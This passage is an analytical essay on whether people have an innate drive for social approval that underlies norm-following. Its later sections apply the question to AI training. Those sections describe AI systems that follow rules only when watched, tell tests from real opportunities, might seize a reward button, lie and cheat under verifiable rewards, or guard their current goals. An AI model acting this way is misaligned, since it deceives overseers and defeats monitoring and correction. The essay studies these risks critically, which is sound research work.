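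Byrnes has a more basic reason to doubt that evolution gave people a drive for status itself. In *Social status part 2/2*, he rejects an innate drive to lead or to imitate successful people because he doesn't think genes could build a drive around anything so abstract. A person has to learn a great deal about how a village or a chess club works to know who is successful in it. An inborn reaction to a face turning towards her would require much less learning. The argument counts against a drive aimed directly at status, but people may still learn to want status because it brings them food, safety and company.

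## Whether the drive is innate

People might learn to want approval, just as they might learn to want status. Byrnes thinks they are born wanting approval, but researchers who argue about norms use "innate" to mean different things. Some mean that the brain has machinery that handles only norms. Byrnes means something less specialised, a reward for being liked, which would also lead people to tell jokes and buy presents. Others think that humans inherit little beyond good memories, an interest in faces and a readiness to learn, and pick up everything specific to norms from one another.

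Suppose a girl grows up among adults who constantly correct each other but ignore what she does. If she has machinery for norms, she should work out the household's rules by watching and come to feel bound by them. If she has only an inborn wish to be liked, she will follow the rules only as far as she hopes it will please someone. If she has only a readiness to learn, she may know the rules without feeling bound by them, since following them has never brought her anything. Nobody could run this experiment, so the argument depends on less direct evidence.

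### Machinery for norms

Sripada and Stich made the main case for mental mechanisms dedicated to norms. They proposed one that learns a society's norms and another that makes people follow and enforce them. In Stich's summary, the first detects norms whose violation is typically punished. This gives a simple answer to the puzzle about comfortable shoes. Nobody punishes people for wearing tight ones, so they learn no norm against it and feel no motive to follow one.

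Once a person has stored a rule, they are automatically motivated to follow it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this to disgust. A person who has come to find something disgusting avoids it without needing a further reason. On this account, a man could still feel bound by the norms of people he has come to hate, whereas Byrnes would expect those norms to stop motivating him.

Heyes groups the evidence that the drive is innate under four headings: all known societies have norms, norms affect survival and reproduction, children follow and enforce them early, and people keep them for their own sake. The evidence under the last heading includes an experiment in which adults paid to punish a wrongdoer. They believed he would never know about the punishment, so they can't have been hoping to reform him.

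She doesn't think this shows that the machinery is innate. Societies that all need their members to cooperate could each have developed norms through ordinary learning. The importance of norms doesn't show it either, since reading is also important and was invented too recently for people to have evolved anything special for it. Nor does children's early start prove it, because adults reveal their attitudes without meaning to teach. Western parents explaining a picture book, for example, mention fairness more often as a reason to help members of one's own group than as a reason to help outsiders. The pleasure of punishing may be much older than norms, since rats, mice and hamsters will work for the chance to fight.

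These replies show only that people could have learned to handle norms, not that they did. Heyes also has direct evidence against specialised machinery, which extends the finding that people mistake what is common for what is required. In one experiment, adults learned about an imaginary hunting tool, the stagnar, and their idea of a normal stagnar blended the usual length with the best length for hunting. In 30 European countries, adults who thought that a questionable act, such as paying cash to avoid tax, was common also tended to think it easier to justify. A mechanism that evolved to detect what a group requires ought to be less likely to confuse that with what is common.

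A defender could answer that frequency is an easily observed clue to what a group will punish, and that missing a real norm may be more harmful than obeying an imaginary one. Heyes calls such an answer a fudge unless someone specifies the conditions in which these mistakes were beneficial and shows that people make them in those conditions today. This demand is fair, and meeting it would considerably strengthen the nativist case.

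### Genes and culture together

Maciej Chudek and Joseph Henrich, who study cultural evolution, proposed in 2011 that genes and culture had shaped norm psychology together. Human groups built up useful knowledge, such as which plants are poisonous, because people copied one another. They also came to share and enforce standards of behaviour. A child who was slow to notice these rules, or didn't care about them, would do badly. Genes that helped children pick up local rules could then spread over many generations, although children still had to learn the rules themselves.

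In *Sentiments, Respect, and the Evolution of Norm Psychology*, the psychologist Matthew Gervais lists the ingredients of their account, including a tendency to learn from prestigious people and from people like oneself, as well as pride, shame, guilt and dislike. Byrnes traces several of these feelings to a single reward, so the two theories often predict the same behaviour. They differ on prestige, because Byrnes doubts that genes could build a bias towards copying the successful. Heyes is also sceptical, and suggests that chimpanzees and young children may copy a high-status individual because he is bigger or louder, or because others are looking at him, and that at least some of the adult tendency is deliberate and learned.

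Everyone in this debate accepts that people learn the content of their norms from their culture. The claim that the drive to adopt norms evolved genetically is harder to check because it concerns changes in the distant past. Its best support is that norms would have been a steady feature of human surroundings for long enough to affect which children thrived.

### Norms as a cultural invention

According to Heyes, small children rely only on processes that many animals share. A toddler learns that giving brings hugs the same way she learns that reaching brings toys. In time, an action that regularly brings smiles can become pleasant to perform. Heyes gives the example of the Victorian child who stood up whenever an adult entered the room. At first he stood for the attention, but eventually standing felt good in itself, or had become such a reflex that he would have found it hard to stay seated.

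Early enforcement can be just as simple. People and other animals like what is familiar and tend to find surprises unpleasant. A child who sees someone do something in an unfamiliar way feels slightly bad and is less friendly to that person, which punishes the unusual behaviour even though the child doesn't intend to.

Culture has its main influence later, when children begin to think about what others expect of them. By talking to adults and to each other, they develop a new way of thinking about what is allowed, required or forbidden. Heyes calls such a skill a "cognitive gadget", a mental tool that each generation builds from general abilities with the help of other people. This way of thinking also changes how people feel. A boy who has not helped his sister may be vaguely uneasy, and once he knows that others expected him to help, the uneasiness becomes guilt.

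Several findings suggest that conversation matters. Parents who use more words such as "must" and "should" have children who use more of them. Six-year-olds usually miss the moral of a story, but they can find it when they explain the story to an adult. Moral reasoning developed further in 10- to 15-year-olds whose parents and friends drew out their opinions and checked that they had understood them. Chinese children start at three to favour people they have seen help others, and German children start at five.

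Parents also pass on genes, so the resemblance between parents' and children's speech could partly be hereditary. More importantly, most of these studies measure how children talk and reason about rules. A boy might learn from his mother how to argue about fairness but already have some inborn reason to care about it. Heyes's case is strongest for normative thought, whereas Byrnes's claim is about motivation.

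### Different mechanisms for different norms

Westra and Andrews doubt that the drive is a single thing that genes or culture could have built. They describe five ways of learning a norm, some of which don't require people to represent a rule at all. Parents tell children to say thank you. A dinner guest notices that her companions are annoyed and works out which rule she has broken. A child copies what most people do. Someone who stands still on an escalator gets jostled until walking feels better. Finally, evolution may have supplied part of a norm directly, such as the urge to look after babies, which each society then develops in its own way.

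The surroundings can also produce much of the behavior that a norm requires. A ski resort may have a rule against leaving the marked runs, with dirty looks or a scolding for those who do. Yet most skiers would stay on the runs anyway, because they are smooth and lead to the lifts and the car park. Explaining why these skiers stay on the runs hardly requires a motive to follow the rule.

On this view, the mechanisms behind norms have no common function and few connections to each other. Westra and Andrews call this strong pluralism and contrast it with Chudek and Henrich's weaker version, in which many mechanisms work together as parts of a system that evolved to handle norms.

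The pluralist definition of a norm requires only conformity and social pressure. It therefore includes the marches of Mormon crickets, which move in swarms because each insect is trying to eat the one in front and escape the one behind. Westra and Andrews accept this consequence. A definition this broad makes it almost certain that norms have many causes, and Byrnes could agree. But he wants to explain the narrower set of cases in which people are proud of keeping a norm and ashamed of breaking it. Pluralism is a problem for his account only if pride and shame themselves have several unrelated sources.

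### How far Byrnes and Heyes disagree

A common objection to Heyes is that a skill as useful as normative thinking would not have stayed cultural. Genes that made it easier to acquire should have spread until children needed hardly any teaching. She replies with research on the fear of snakes. Evolution has made snakes attract attention, but people learn about snakes and flowers by the same calculations and lose a learned fear of either at the same rate. She concludes that natural selection mostly changes what people notice and what motivates them, not how they learn.

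Heyes accepts that humans inherit a bias towards faces and voices and a greater sensitivity to social rewards than their ancestors had. She calls such changes "Small Ordinary", in contrast to the "Big Special" machinery she rejects. Byrnes proposes a change of the "Small Ordinary" kind. His theory has an inborn reward for approval but no norm module, so he agrees with Heyes on the question that divides her most sharply from Sripada and Stich.

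They differ more over how much structure the inherited part has. The circuit Byrnes proposes would treat friends and enemies differently and respond most to people who are paying attention, which is much more specific than a general increase in the value of smiles. Whether the circuit still counts as small is partly subjective, but researchers could find out whether the brain contains it.

A second difference concerns rules that people keep in private. For Heyes, the Victorian child likes standing up because smiles once came with it. By Byrnes's reasoning, that pleasure should fade when the smiles stop, unless imagined approval renews it. A man who learned to stand for visitors, and who now lives among people indifferent to the custom, would help test this. If he still enjoys standing after 20 years, and never pictures anyone who would have approved, then pleasure that came from other people's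 smiles lasts longer than Byrnes expects.

They also disagree about what comes first in shame and pride. Byrnes thinks that another person's approval is rewarding before a child has been taught how to interpret it. Heyes thinks that a child starts with feelings that are merely pleasant or unpleasant and learns to turn them into pride or guilt. She has since agreed with critics that her account said too little about motivation and feeling, which she had neglected because they were not central to Sripada and Stich's project. One could fill that gap with Byrnes's claim about approval and keep Heyes's explanation of how people come to think in rules. The combination seems more plausible than either theory alone, though Heyes would have to accept an inborn wish for approval more elaborate than she has so far described.

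### Why evolution might favour internalising over calculating

A person who could perfectly calculate what was in her own interest would not need internalised norms. She would follow a rule whenever doing so benefited her, including through her reputation, and break it otherwise. Evolution should apparently have favoured people like her.

Byrnes answers that people are not good enough at calculating. Someone who cannot feel pain knows that burns are bad for him but is often careless about them, because a distant consequence does not motivate him as pain would. In the same way, a young man in an ancient band of hunters might have understood that he would need allies next year and still not have bothered to be agreeable today. If he liked being liked, he would have gained the allies without planning to. He would sometimes have sought approval that was of no use to him, but Byrnes thinks this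 would have done him less harm than forgetting about his reputation. Byrnes adds that many norms exist for good reasons that nobody can see, so following them was probably useful too.

This also suggests why humans did not evolve an urge to moralise about shoes. Tight shoes hurt at once, so pain is enough to discourage people from wearing them. The benefits of a good reputation are delayed and uncertain, so an immediate reward would make more difference there. The argument is sensible and explains why an innate reward would be useful, but it doesn't rule out that children acquire one through ordinary learning.

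The economist Robert Frank gave a different answer in his 1988 book *Passions Within Reason*. Suppose two people could run a shop together, and either could steal from the till without the other finding out. Two people who cared only about their own gain would not go into business, since each would expect the other to steal. Someone who would feel terrible about stealing can be a safe partner, and if others can see this about her, she will get offers that a purely selfish person would not. She gives up the money she might have stolen but gains the chance to run the shop. Frank thought emotions could work this way because they are hard to fake, since blushing and changes in the voice reveal what people feel.

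His account explains why real conviction might work better than pretence, which Barnett's remarks about trust did not. The explanation holds only if people can tell conviction from pretence often enough. *A lineage explanation of human normative guidance* makes a related argument about food. If a hunt depends on sharing afterwards, it makes sense to choose companions who find sharing rewarding in itself. But nobody can see another person's motives directly, so a companion has to prove them through some sacrifice.

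The economist Herbert Gintis published a model in 2003 in which a gene controls the capacity to internalise norms. He showed that the gene can persist if the norms people internalise usually benefit the person who holds them. If a society teaches its children to wash, to work hard and to die for their neighbours, a child who internalises all three lessons will be healthier and more prosperous on average than one who internalises none, even though the last lesson might kill her. Norms that harm the people who hold them can therefore persist alongside useful ones. Gintis also used competition between groups to explain why these harmful norms tend to be ones that help others.

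His model makes Byrnes's shoe example more puzzling. If evolution favoured internalisation because it made people do what was good for them, we would expect people to readily internalise useful private practices. They have arguably internalised washing, but people also judge those who don't wash, so it is hard to say whether washing became a norm because it is useful or because of that judgement.

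### A model of internalisation

Sergey Gavrilets and Peter Richerson modelled groups that face joint tasks, such as defending their territory, in 2017. Members can take part or leave the work to others, and they can punish those who shirk. In simplified form, each person chooses the action with the highest value of

U = (1 − η) × π + η × v

Here π is her material payoff, and v is the value the group teaches its members to place on an action, which is zero for shirking. She inherits η, the weight she gives to norms, which is between 0 and 1.

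Suppose that taking part gives a person a payoff of 3 and shirking gives her 5, because she enjoys the results without the effort. The group values taking part at 6. With η = 0, she compares 3 with 5 and shirks. With η = 0.2, taking part is worth 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 6 = 3.6 and shirking is worth 0.8 × 5 = 4, so she still shirks. With η = 0.5, the figures are 4.5 and 2.5, so she takes part.

The problem is hard because people in the model choose by U, but the number of children they have depends on π. The person with η = 0.5 is content with her choice but ends up with 3 while the shirker beside her has 5, so evolution within the group selects against people like her.

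Punishment can reverse this. Suppose that punishing a shirker lowers the punisher's payoff by 1 and the shirker's by 3, and that the group gives punishing a value of 4. For someone with η = 0.25, punishing is worth 0.75 × (−1) + 0.25 × 4 = 0.25, so she does it. The shirker now ends up with 2, less than the 3 he would have had by taking part. So a fairly weak attachment to norms, if it makes people punish, can make cooperation the better choice even for those with no attachment. Gavrilets and Richerson found that internalisation evolved much more easily when groups promoted punishment than when they promoted only taking part.

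Most people in their simulations ended up with intermediate values of η, but a few were willing to make extreme sacrifices and a few were immune to norms. Later models have built on theirs. *Cooperation, social norm internalization, and hierarchical societies* adds fights between pairs of individuals over what the group produced, and finds that equal societies can turn into cooperative but hierarchical ones. *Coevolution of norm psychology and cooperation through exapted conformity* gives people different norm psychologies and puts them in groups of 16 for more than 40 rounds of joint work, under two types of social norm.

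These models show that natural selection could have favoured a weight on norms, but not that it did. As *A lineage explanation of human normative guidance* notes, Gavrilets and Richerson assumed that people could already learn norms by reinforcement, and they built in a heritable η from the start. The models also don't identify the motive, since η could stand for Sripada and Stich's machinery or for Byrnes's wish to be liked.

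Another equation by Gavrilets, which *Modelling social norms* sets out, does separate the motives:

u = A₀π − ½A₁(x − y)² − ½A₂(x − p)² − ½A₃(x − q)² − ½A₄(x − G)²

Here x is the person's action and each A is a weight. She loses something when x departs from her own view of what is right (y), from what she thinks her peers approve of (p), from what she expects them to do (q) or from what an authority promotes (G). Suppose a woman believes she should volunteer for four hours a week, while her friends think two is plenty. If her own view and her friends' opinion have equal weight and nothing else matters, she does best by volunteering for three hours. If her friends' opinion had no weight, she would volunteer for four.

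In one part of the model, her own view, y, then moves a fraction of the way towards what she does. If the fraction is a tenth, three hours of volunteering lowers her standard from 4 to 3.9. People in this model partly come to believe in whatever they have been doing, which is close to Barnett's original idea. Gavrilets applied it to situations in which one person's choice affects others. If the same rule were applied to shoes, it would turn every lifelong practice into a personal norm, so something outside the equation has to determine which actions people have moral views about.

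### Psychopathy

Byrnes's claim would gain support if some people lacked the drive and followed norms only when doing so benefited them. He believes sociopaths are like this. He suggests that their brains have chronically low arousal, which would leave them bored and seeking thrills, and would also make approval less rewarding to them.

Most experiments have tested what psychopaths know about norms, not their drive to adopt them. In 1995 the psychologist James Blair gave Turiel's questions about moral and conventional rules to a small number of psychopaths in British secure hospitals and to other patients there. The other patients drew the usual distinction between the two kinds of rule, but the psychopaths did not, and they referred less often to the victim's welfare. Surprisingly, they treated breaches of convention as moral wrongs, saying the acts would be wrong even if the rules allowed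 them. Blair suspected that they wanted to show that they had reformed.

In 2012, Eyal Aharoni and colleagues tried to remove the temptation to make a good impression by condemning everything. They gave 109 prisoners a list of acts, told them how many of those acts other people considered wrong regardless of the rules, and asked them to pick those out. Overall psychopathy scores did not predict how accurately the prisoners chose, although intelligence and some components of psychopathy did. This larger, better-designed study gives little reason to think that psychopaths can't tell moral rules from conventions.

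This supports Byrnes's argument, because it makes ignorance a less likely explanation of how psychopaths behave. But clinicians count a lack of guilt among the signs of psychopathy, so it is unsurprising that people with the diagnosis feel little of it. Researchers would learn more by having them do the traffic-light task first alone and then with an observer, and comparing them with other prisoners of similar patience and intelligence.

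Even a clear result would leave the missing motive open to interpretation. Heyes cites evidence that psychopaths have trouble with learning in general, including learning that has nothing to do with norms, so they may have started with the usual wish for approval and failed to learn from other people's reactions. Gervais considers the core of norm psychology to be respect, a lasting attitude that makes one person give weight to another's wishes, and he describes psychopathy as "dispositional contempt". His view resembles the older version of Byrnes's theory, in which people followed the norms of those they admired. But respecting nobody is not quite the same as getting no pleasure from being liked, and a vain psychopath who loves applause but despises the audience would fit Gervais's description better.

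### Autism and being observed

In 2011 Keise Izuma and colleagues asked autistic and non-autistic adults to make real donations to charity, sometimes alone and sometimes in front of an observer. Only the non-autistic participants gave more when someone was watching. Both groups did better on an attention test when observed, so the autistic participants had noticed the observer and reacted to him in other ways.

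The result suggests that the effect of an audience on generosity depends on something more specific than alertness to other people, and that some people have less of it. This does not contradict Byrnes, who had limited his original claim to neurotypical people. However, the autistic participants still gave when they were alone. Unless they were imagining an audience, they apparently had some other motive, such as concern for the people the charity helped. That favours Westra and Andrews's view that motives for the same behaviour differ from person to person.

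The study was small, and later work complicates its result. Eilidh Cage and colleagues reported in 2013 that autistic adults again gave no more to charity when observed, but did give more to an observer who could later give something back. The increase was smaller than in other participants. Autistic adults could evidently think about their reputation when they had something to gain. This looks more like a difference in what people find rewarding than an inability to imagine other people's opinions. But autistic adults have often had very different experiences of other people since childhood, including rejection, and may have learned that trying to make a good impression seldom works.

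### The argument from variation

Byrnes makes a more general argument about differences between people in reply to a reader, who objected that he was treating both the universality of status-seeking and its variability as signs of an innate drive. He answered that behaviour that differs between societies is probably a learned norm, but he takes differences in how much people from similar surroundings want something as a sign of an innate drive. He asks why only some people would have a habit if it were simply a good idea that everyone could learn.

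Byrnes compares the wish for status to hunger and pain, which everyone has but some people feel more. He thinks that inborn settings in the brain account for much of this variation. Suppose the brain scores a thought by how much it suggests that others look up to the person having it, then multiplies the score by a personal factor. A compliment that scores 10 gives a reward of 5 to someone whose factor is 0.5, but only 0.5 to someone whose factor is 0.05. When a reader said that he felt no emotions about status, Byrnes replied that his factor must be very low.

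The argument doesn't show that the drive is innate. People who grow up in one town have different friends, teachers and luck, and they fail to learn many things that would be good for them. Even if genes cause the differences in obedience, they need not act through a drive. Twin studies find that differences in reading ability are substantially heritable in societies where everyone goes to school, yet no one is born with a drive to read. Genes affect reading through eyesight, memory and attention. In the same way, genes that affect anxiety or self-control could make some people more obedient than others.

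Byrnes's rule about variation between societies raises a different problem for him, because norms are stronger in some societies than in others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes research by Michele Gelfand and colleagues on "tight" cultures, which have many strict norms and tolerate little deviation, and "loose" ones, which are more lenient. Tight cultures have tended to face more invasions, disease or scarcity. If people in some societies hold to norms more strongly than people in others, then by Byrnes's rule some of that strength is learned. He can reply that threats change how often people approve and disapprove of each other, while the inborn reward stays the same. But to support that reply, he would need a way to measure the reward separately from the behaviour.

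The reader who felt no emotions about status said that he and his children also reacted less than most people to many other things, including hunger. He suspected a general difference in how strongly their brains weighed sensations. This idea can be tested. If that is the usual pattern, people who care little about approval should also be relatively indifferent to food and pain. If the desire for approval varies independently, many people should care little about approval but react strongly to food and pain, or the reverse.

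### Findings that would separate the positions

Unlike Byrnes, Heyes asks what variation in normative thinking correlates with. If children who have heard less talk about rules develop normative thinking later, culture is probably responsible, but if all children develop it on time, even those with too little experience to learn it from, genes probably are. She calls for a new kind of behavioural genetics that records children's chances to learn as carefully as their DNA, and she notes that researchers on norms have seldom studied such differences within a society.

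She also suggests an experiment in which researchers reward toddlers for doing the opposite of what adults do, then show them an action. If children's protests come from ordinary learning, they should object when a puppet copies the adult. If they have a dedicated norm system, the training should make little difference. Byrnes's theory falls between the two, because the reward would presumably include smiles. To test it, the researchers could reward some children with an adult's delight and others with a toy from a machine. He should expect the delight to make children protest more, even if both rewards got them to act equally well.

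Strong pluralism could be tested by asking adults who have recently lost all respect for a group they once admired, such as former members of a strict religious community, which of its norms they still feel bound by. If the norms faded together, that would point to a single source, such as the wish for the group's approval. If someone had happily given up the dress code and the diet but still felt ashamed of an idle Saturday, her case would be easier to explain on Westra and Andrews's view, or on Sripada and Stich's if the surviving norms were the ones people had been punished most for breaking.

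## What AI systems learn from imitation and from reward

Programmers can build an AI system without a wish to be liked, which nobody can do with a child. Such systems offer a rough way to see how much norm-following can come from other sources, such as copying people or earning rewards.

Knowing a norm, behaving as it requires and having a motive to keep it are different things, and an AI system could have any one of them without the others. A confidence trickster knows how an honest financial adviser behaves. He may behave that way for months, until a client trusts him with her savings, but he has no motive to stay honest after that. A lift that holds its doors for slow passengers does what courtesy requires without knowing anything about manners.

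### Predicting what people find appropriate

A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, learns mainly by predicting the next word in enormous amounts of human-written text. In *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) tested how much such models learn about everyday manners. They used a survey that combined 37 kinds of behaviour, such as laughing or taking a selfie, with 15 situations, such as a job interview or a bus ride, to make 555 scenarios. The survey's 555 American participants had each rated 50 scenarios from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate). The researchers asked GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model, to estimate the average rating for every scenario.

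The model's estimates accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in the average ratings. They were closer to the average than the ratings of any of the 555 participants. Participants could give only whole numbers, so the researchers also rounded the model's estimates, and they were still closer than the ratings of 553 participants. In August 2025 the researchers repeated the test with three newer models. Gemini 2.5 Pro did better than 98.7 per cent of participants, GPT-5 better than 97.8 per cent and Claude Sonnet 4 better than 96 per cent.

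However, the models predicted the average rating, while the people gave their own opinions. A woman who sees nothing wrong with singing on a bus would have counted as inaccurate, even if she knew that most Americans disagree with her. Strimling and colleagues reply that when people rate how appropriate something is, they are mostly reporting a shared standard. This is probably true of belching in church, but less so of behaviour that people disagree about. Asking the participants to predict the average too would have been fairer.

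Some of GPT-4.5's mistakes were odd. It rated the appropriateness of waving to a friend in one's own room at about 3, while people rated it 7.7. It also rated reading in church much lower than people did, and running at a football game much higher, perhaps because the players run. Models from different companies tended to make similar mistakes, so the cause may be what people do and don't write down.

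Even a perfect score would measure only knowledge of norms, because a system can predict that Americans disapprove of shouting in church without disapproving of it itself. Byrnes accepts that language models pick up culture by predicting text, but he thinks people absorb the culture around them because their innate drives make them want to. The result is therefore compatible with his theory. It also supports part of Heyes's, because the models learned many norms from language without any built-in machinery specific to norms.

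### Behaving well by imitation

A language model that can predict how a polite shop assistant would answer a complaint can also write the answer. Developers usually train the model further with human feedback. They collect examples of good and bad answers, use them to train a second program to score answers, and adjust the language model so that its answers score higher. Byrnes thinks this mostly makes the answers more polite and relevant, while slightly reducing the model's abilities.

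He agrees that language models behave to some extent as if they had Approval Reward, and attributes this to imitation, since they learned from text by people who do have it. He considers today's language models basically fine, and credits this mostly to what they copied from humans. One reader went further and told him he would rather have the world ruled by a being with the morality of Claude Opus, an Anthropic model, than by a randomly chosen human.

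Optimists see no reason for this to change. Another reader argued that building sophisticated AI that doesn't ruthlessly pursue a goal seems very feasible, because companies are already doing it. Pessimists answer that the good behaviour is fake or brittle and will break down as models become more powerful. Byrnes says he can't take a side because he doesn't expect language models to lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can invent technologies and carry out complex projects as people do.

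Byrnes's answer to the optimists concerns where an AI gets its abilities. An AI can imitate people, or rely on rules of thumb that people wrote for it, as the chess computer Deep Blue did. Byrnes thinks neither method can take an AI far beyond what humans already know. To go further, it has to search for whatever achieves its goal, as the game-playing program AlphaZero does. Nobody knows how to build a superhuman Go player without producing something that single-mindedly tries to win. Byrnes considers it an open question whether an AI could be superhuman at founding and running companies without being ruthless too.

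Go is a poor guide to that question because a program that only plays Go has nobody to cheat. Running a company means constantly dealing with people, and an AI that learned the job partly by imitation might pick up some of their scruples along with their skills. But Byrnes expects developers to rely more and more on rewards, which would weaken the influence of imitation. He also expects competition to favour AIs that are determined and willing to bend rules, because they will have to get things done while people try to manipulate them. These predictions could come true even if he is wrong about the limits of language models.

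### The reward button

Byrnes describes a robot whose owner secretly presses a reward button whenever he notices it following a rule. The example illustrates what Byrnes fears as rewards become more important. The owner keeps the button secret because a robot that knew about it would come to want it pressed, and might eventually seize it. Even with the button secret, Byrnes expects the robot to want only to be noticed following rules, and to take no pride in following them.

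Suppose the rule is to sweep under the sofa. Each time the robot sweeps there, it loses 1 point for the battery power it uses, and it gains 3 points if the owner sees it. The owner is at home half the time. A robot that always sweeps there nets 2 points when he is in and loses 1 when he is out, an average of 0.5. A robot that sweeps there only when he is in averages 1 point, because it loses nothing when he is out. Training reinforces whatever scores higher, so it pushes the robot towards sweeping under the sofa only when the owner is at home.

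This result depends on the robot being able to tell whether the owner is at home. If it can't, sweeping under the sofa every time earns an average of 0.5 and never sweeping there earns an average of 0, so training will favour sweeping. Human habits can likewise survive unrewarded occasions as long as people don't distinguish them from rewarded ones. Byrnes expects very capable AIs to be good at telling when someone is checking on them.

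Byrnes's *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming* (2025) extends the argument to most reward functions engineers use. He calls a reward function "behaviorist" if it depends only on what an AI visibly does and what happens in the world. A video game's score and the program that scores a chatbot's answers are both behaviorist. Such a function can penalise only the lies it detects, so Byrnes thinks an AI trained with it will learn to avoid getting caught. He believes human social drives work differently because they respond to thoughts.

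Developers could respond by giving an AI what looks like a safe opportunity to break a rule, then penalising it for taking the opportunity. Byrnes compares this AI to a prisoner who has tried to escape several times and been harshly punished. If a riot leaves the guards dead and the front gate open, he will still walk out, because the punishments taught him which attempts fail without making him want to stay in prison.

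The comparison is vivid but somewhat unfair, because the prisoner wanted to be free before anyone punished him. An AI trained by rewards from the beginning needn't have started with a wish to break the rules. Byrnes has a better argument for how it would acquire one. An AI learns to follow rules partly by breaking them, and no monitor catches every breach. Some undetected breaches will have brought rewards, which would teach the AI that it can gain by breaking rules when nobody notices.

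Another objection is that training might teach AI systems to "follow the rules" rather than "follow the rules unless nobody will find out", because the first lesson is simpler. Byrnes answers that AI systems already learn rules with exceptions. A program playing Pac-Man can learn that touching a ghost is bad except when the ghost has turned blue. If undetected rule-breaking reliably leads to higher scores, an exception for it should be no harder to learn.

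The most obvious objection is that developers have trained chatbots with such rewards for years, and the chatbots show no sign of wanting to launch coups. Byrnes replies that this training is too weak to produce cunning plans. If developers trained a model too hard this way, it would produce nonsense, such as the word "bean" over and over, so they limit how much each round of training can change it. He worries more about a newer method that rewards models for solving problems whose answers a computer can check. In 2025 he wrote that models trained this way had often lied and cheated, though he thought they probably weren't yet scheming in the way he fears.

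Byrnes admits that his argument isn't conclusive, because training doesn't always find the strategy with the highest score. Human children are a further difficulty for it. Parents can reward only what they see, and they miss many of their children's lies, yet most children grow up with some attachment to honesty. Byrnes attributes this to an innate reward that responds to a child's own thoughts. But if Heyes is right that the pleasure of keeping a norm can develop from ordinary smiles and scoldings, then imperfectly monitored rewards sometimes produce a real motive, and an AI trained with similar rewards might acquire one too.

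### Telling the motives apart

Watching an AI behave well during training doesn't reveal why it does so, because different motives can all lead to behaviour that scores well. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, describes several rival predictions about the motives that training with rewards produces. A powerful AI might come to pursue reward for its own sake. It might instead acquire habits of thought suited to particular situations, without ever thinking about reward. Or it might develop an almost arbitrary long-term goal. An AI that wanted to build a giant statue, for example, might work hard in training so that developers would put it to use.

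*A lineage explanation of human normative guidance* suggests that measuring how much compliance depends on outside reward could help. Suppose two AI assistants both keep customers' secrets in 99 conversations out of 100 while they are rewarded for it. Researchers then reverse the incentives, so that revealing a secret helps the assistant with its task, and make the conversation seem unrecorded. One assistant still keeps the secret 97 times out of 100, and the other only 40 times. The first assistant's behaviour depends much less on reward, even though both kept secrets equally often in training.

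Even the assistant that passed might not be motivated by the norm. It might be imitating discreet people, or it might have noticed that it was being tested. Byrnes expects very powerful AIs to be able to tell tests from real opportunities. The experiment that left people alone with a red light on a screen had a similar problem, since some participants may have obeyed for the experimenter's benefit.

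The survey of manners can't fill this gap, because a wrong answer would have gained the models nothing. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* reports that AI systems are starting to show signs of motivations resembling reward-seeking. Like Byrnes's remark about lying and cheating, this is a broad judgement by people who already take the danger seriously. It gives some reason to doubt that good behaviour in training will always carry over, but much less than a controlled comparison of the two assistants would.

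### Agents that don't want approval

Byrnes expects AGI to come from systems that learn mainly by reinforcement, as he thinks the brain does, and not from language models. He thinks such a system would have no Approval Reward unless its programmers deliberately wrote it into the reward function. He doesn't think anyone should expect programmers to do this by default, because nobody yet knows how and it would be unlike almost anything in the research literature.

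His argument is strongest for an idealised agent called a utility maximiser, which assigns a number to every possible outcome and takes the action it expects to lead to the highest number. If that number is the count of paperclips in the world, the agent will keep a promise only when it expects this to lead to more paperclips than breaking it would. It might know every norm in the survey and obey most of them, but it would never regard any of them as binding.

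Byrnes adds that a utility maximiser would want to keep its current desires. If it wants to cure cancer, it also wants to go on wanting to cure cancer, because losing the desire would make a cure less likely. People, however, are often pleased that their values have changed over the years. Byrnes attributes this to Approval Reward, since our friends usually admire people who grow and change. As far as he can tell, the usual theory of utility maximisers can't include this kind of motive in a way that would produce its familiar human effects.

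Making the agent maximise other people's approval would not solve this, because it would care about approval only as a quantity to increase, as it might have cared about paperclips. It would flatter people or hide its mistakes whenever that got it more approval. Humans do these things too, but Byrnes thinks that imagined disapproval makes most people uncomfortable even when the deception works.

### A taboo on harmless berries

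Simulated agents can nevertheless learn to enforce rules on one another. In *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (2022), Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had a group of reinforcement learners forage for berries in a simulated landscape. One kind of berry was poisonous, but it took effect only after a delay, so an agent that had eaten several kinds before its health declined would have trouble working out which one had harmed it.

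The agents learned to avoid the poisonous berry better when eating it was taboo, meaning that other agents punished anyone who ate it. Punishment came sooner than the illness and was easier to connect with the berry.

The researchers then added a taboo on a harmless berry. The group did better overall, even though the agents had lost a source of food and had more punishments to avoid. The researchers think this is because a pointless rule can help agents learn to enforce and obey rules in general. An agent that had practised punishing the eaters of harmless berries would be better at punishing the eaters of poisonous ones.

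The advantage didn't last throughout the agents' training. Köster, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2020) found in an earlier version of the work, *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement*, that the harmless taboo improved results in the middle stages of learning. Extra practice should help most at that point, because agents that have already mastered enforcement have little left to gain.

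*Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (2018) had already argued that such rules could be useful. It calls a rule silly if following it brings no direct material benefit to anyone else, such as the rule that men take off their hats in church. Speed limits are important rules because other road users are safer when a driver obeys them. The paper shows mathematically that if silly rules impose no burden, groups with more of them achieve higher payoffs. A plausible reason is that people can watch how a group treats small breaches before they have to rely on it in serious matters. A newcomer who sees someone scolded for wearing a hat in church learns, at little risk, that people there enforce their rules.

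The berry simulation shows that a group can enforce an arbitrary rule without its members having any innate desire to be liked. Byrnes can accept this result, because he doesn't need to claim that norm enforcement is impossible without such a desire. Reinforcement learners repeat whatever scores well, so these agents must have learned to punish because it improved their scores, and Byrnes would expect them to stop if they could tell that it no longer did. He wants to explain why people feel proud of keeping a rule, and nothing in the simulation required the agents to feel anything like pride.

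The result is a bigger problem for his use of useless norms as evidence. If arbitrary rules help groups learn to enforce important ones, groups with such rules might have prospered even if their members were mostly responding to punishment. In that case, we may not need a special motive to explain why people readily follow fashions and taboos that benefit nobody. The simulation shows that this is possible, but it provides little evidence about whether it happened in human history.

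### Whether institutions need people who care about norms

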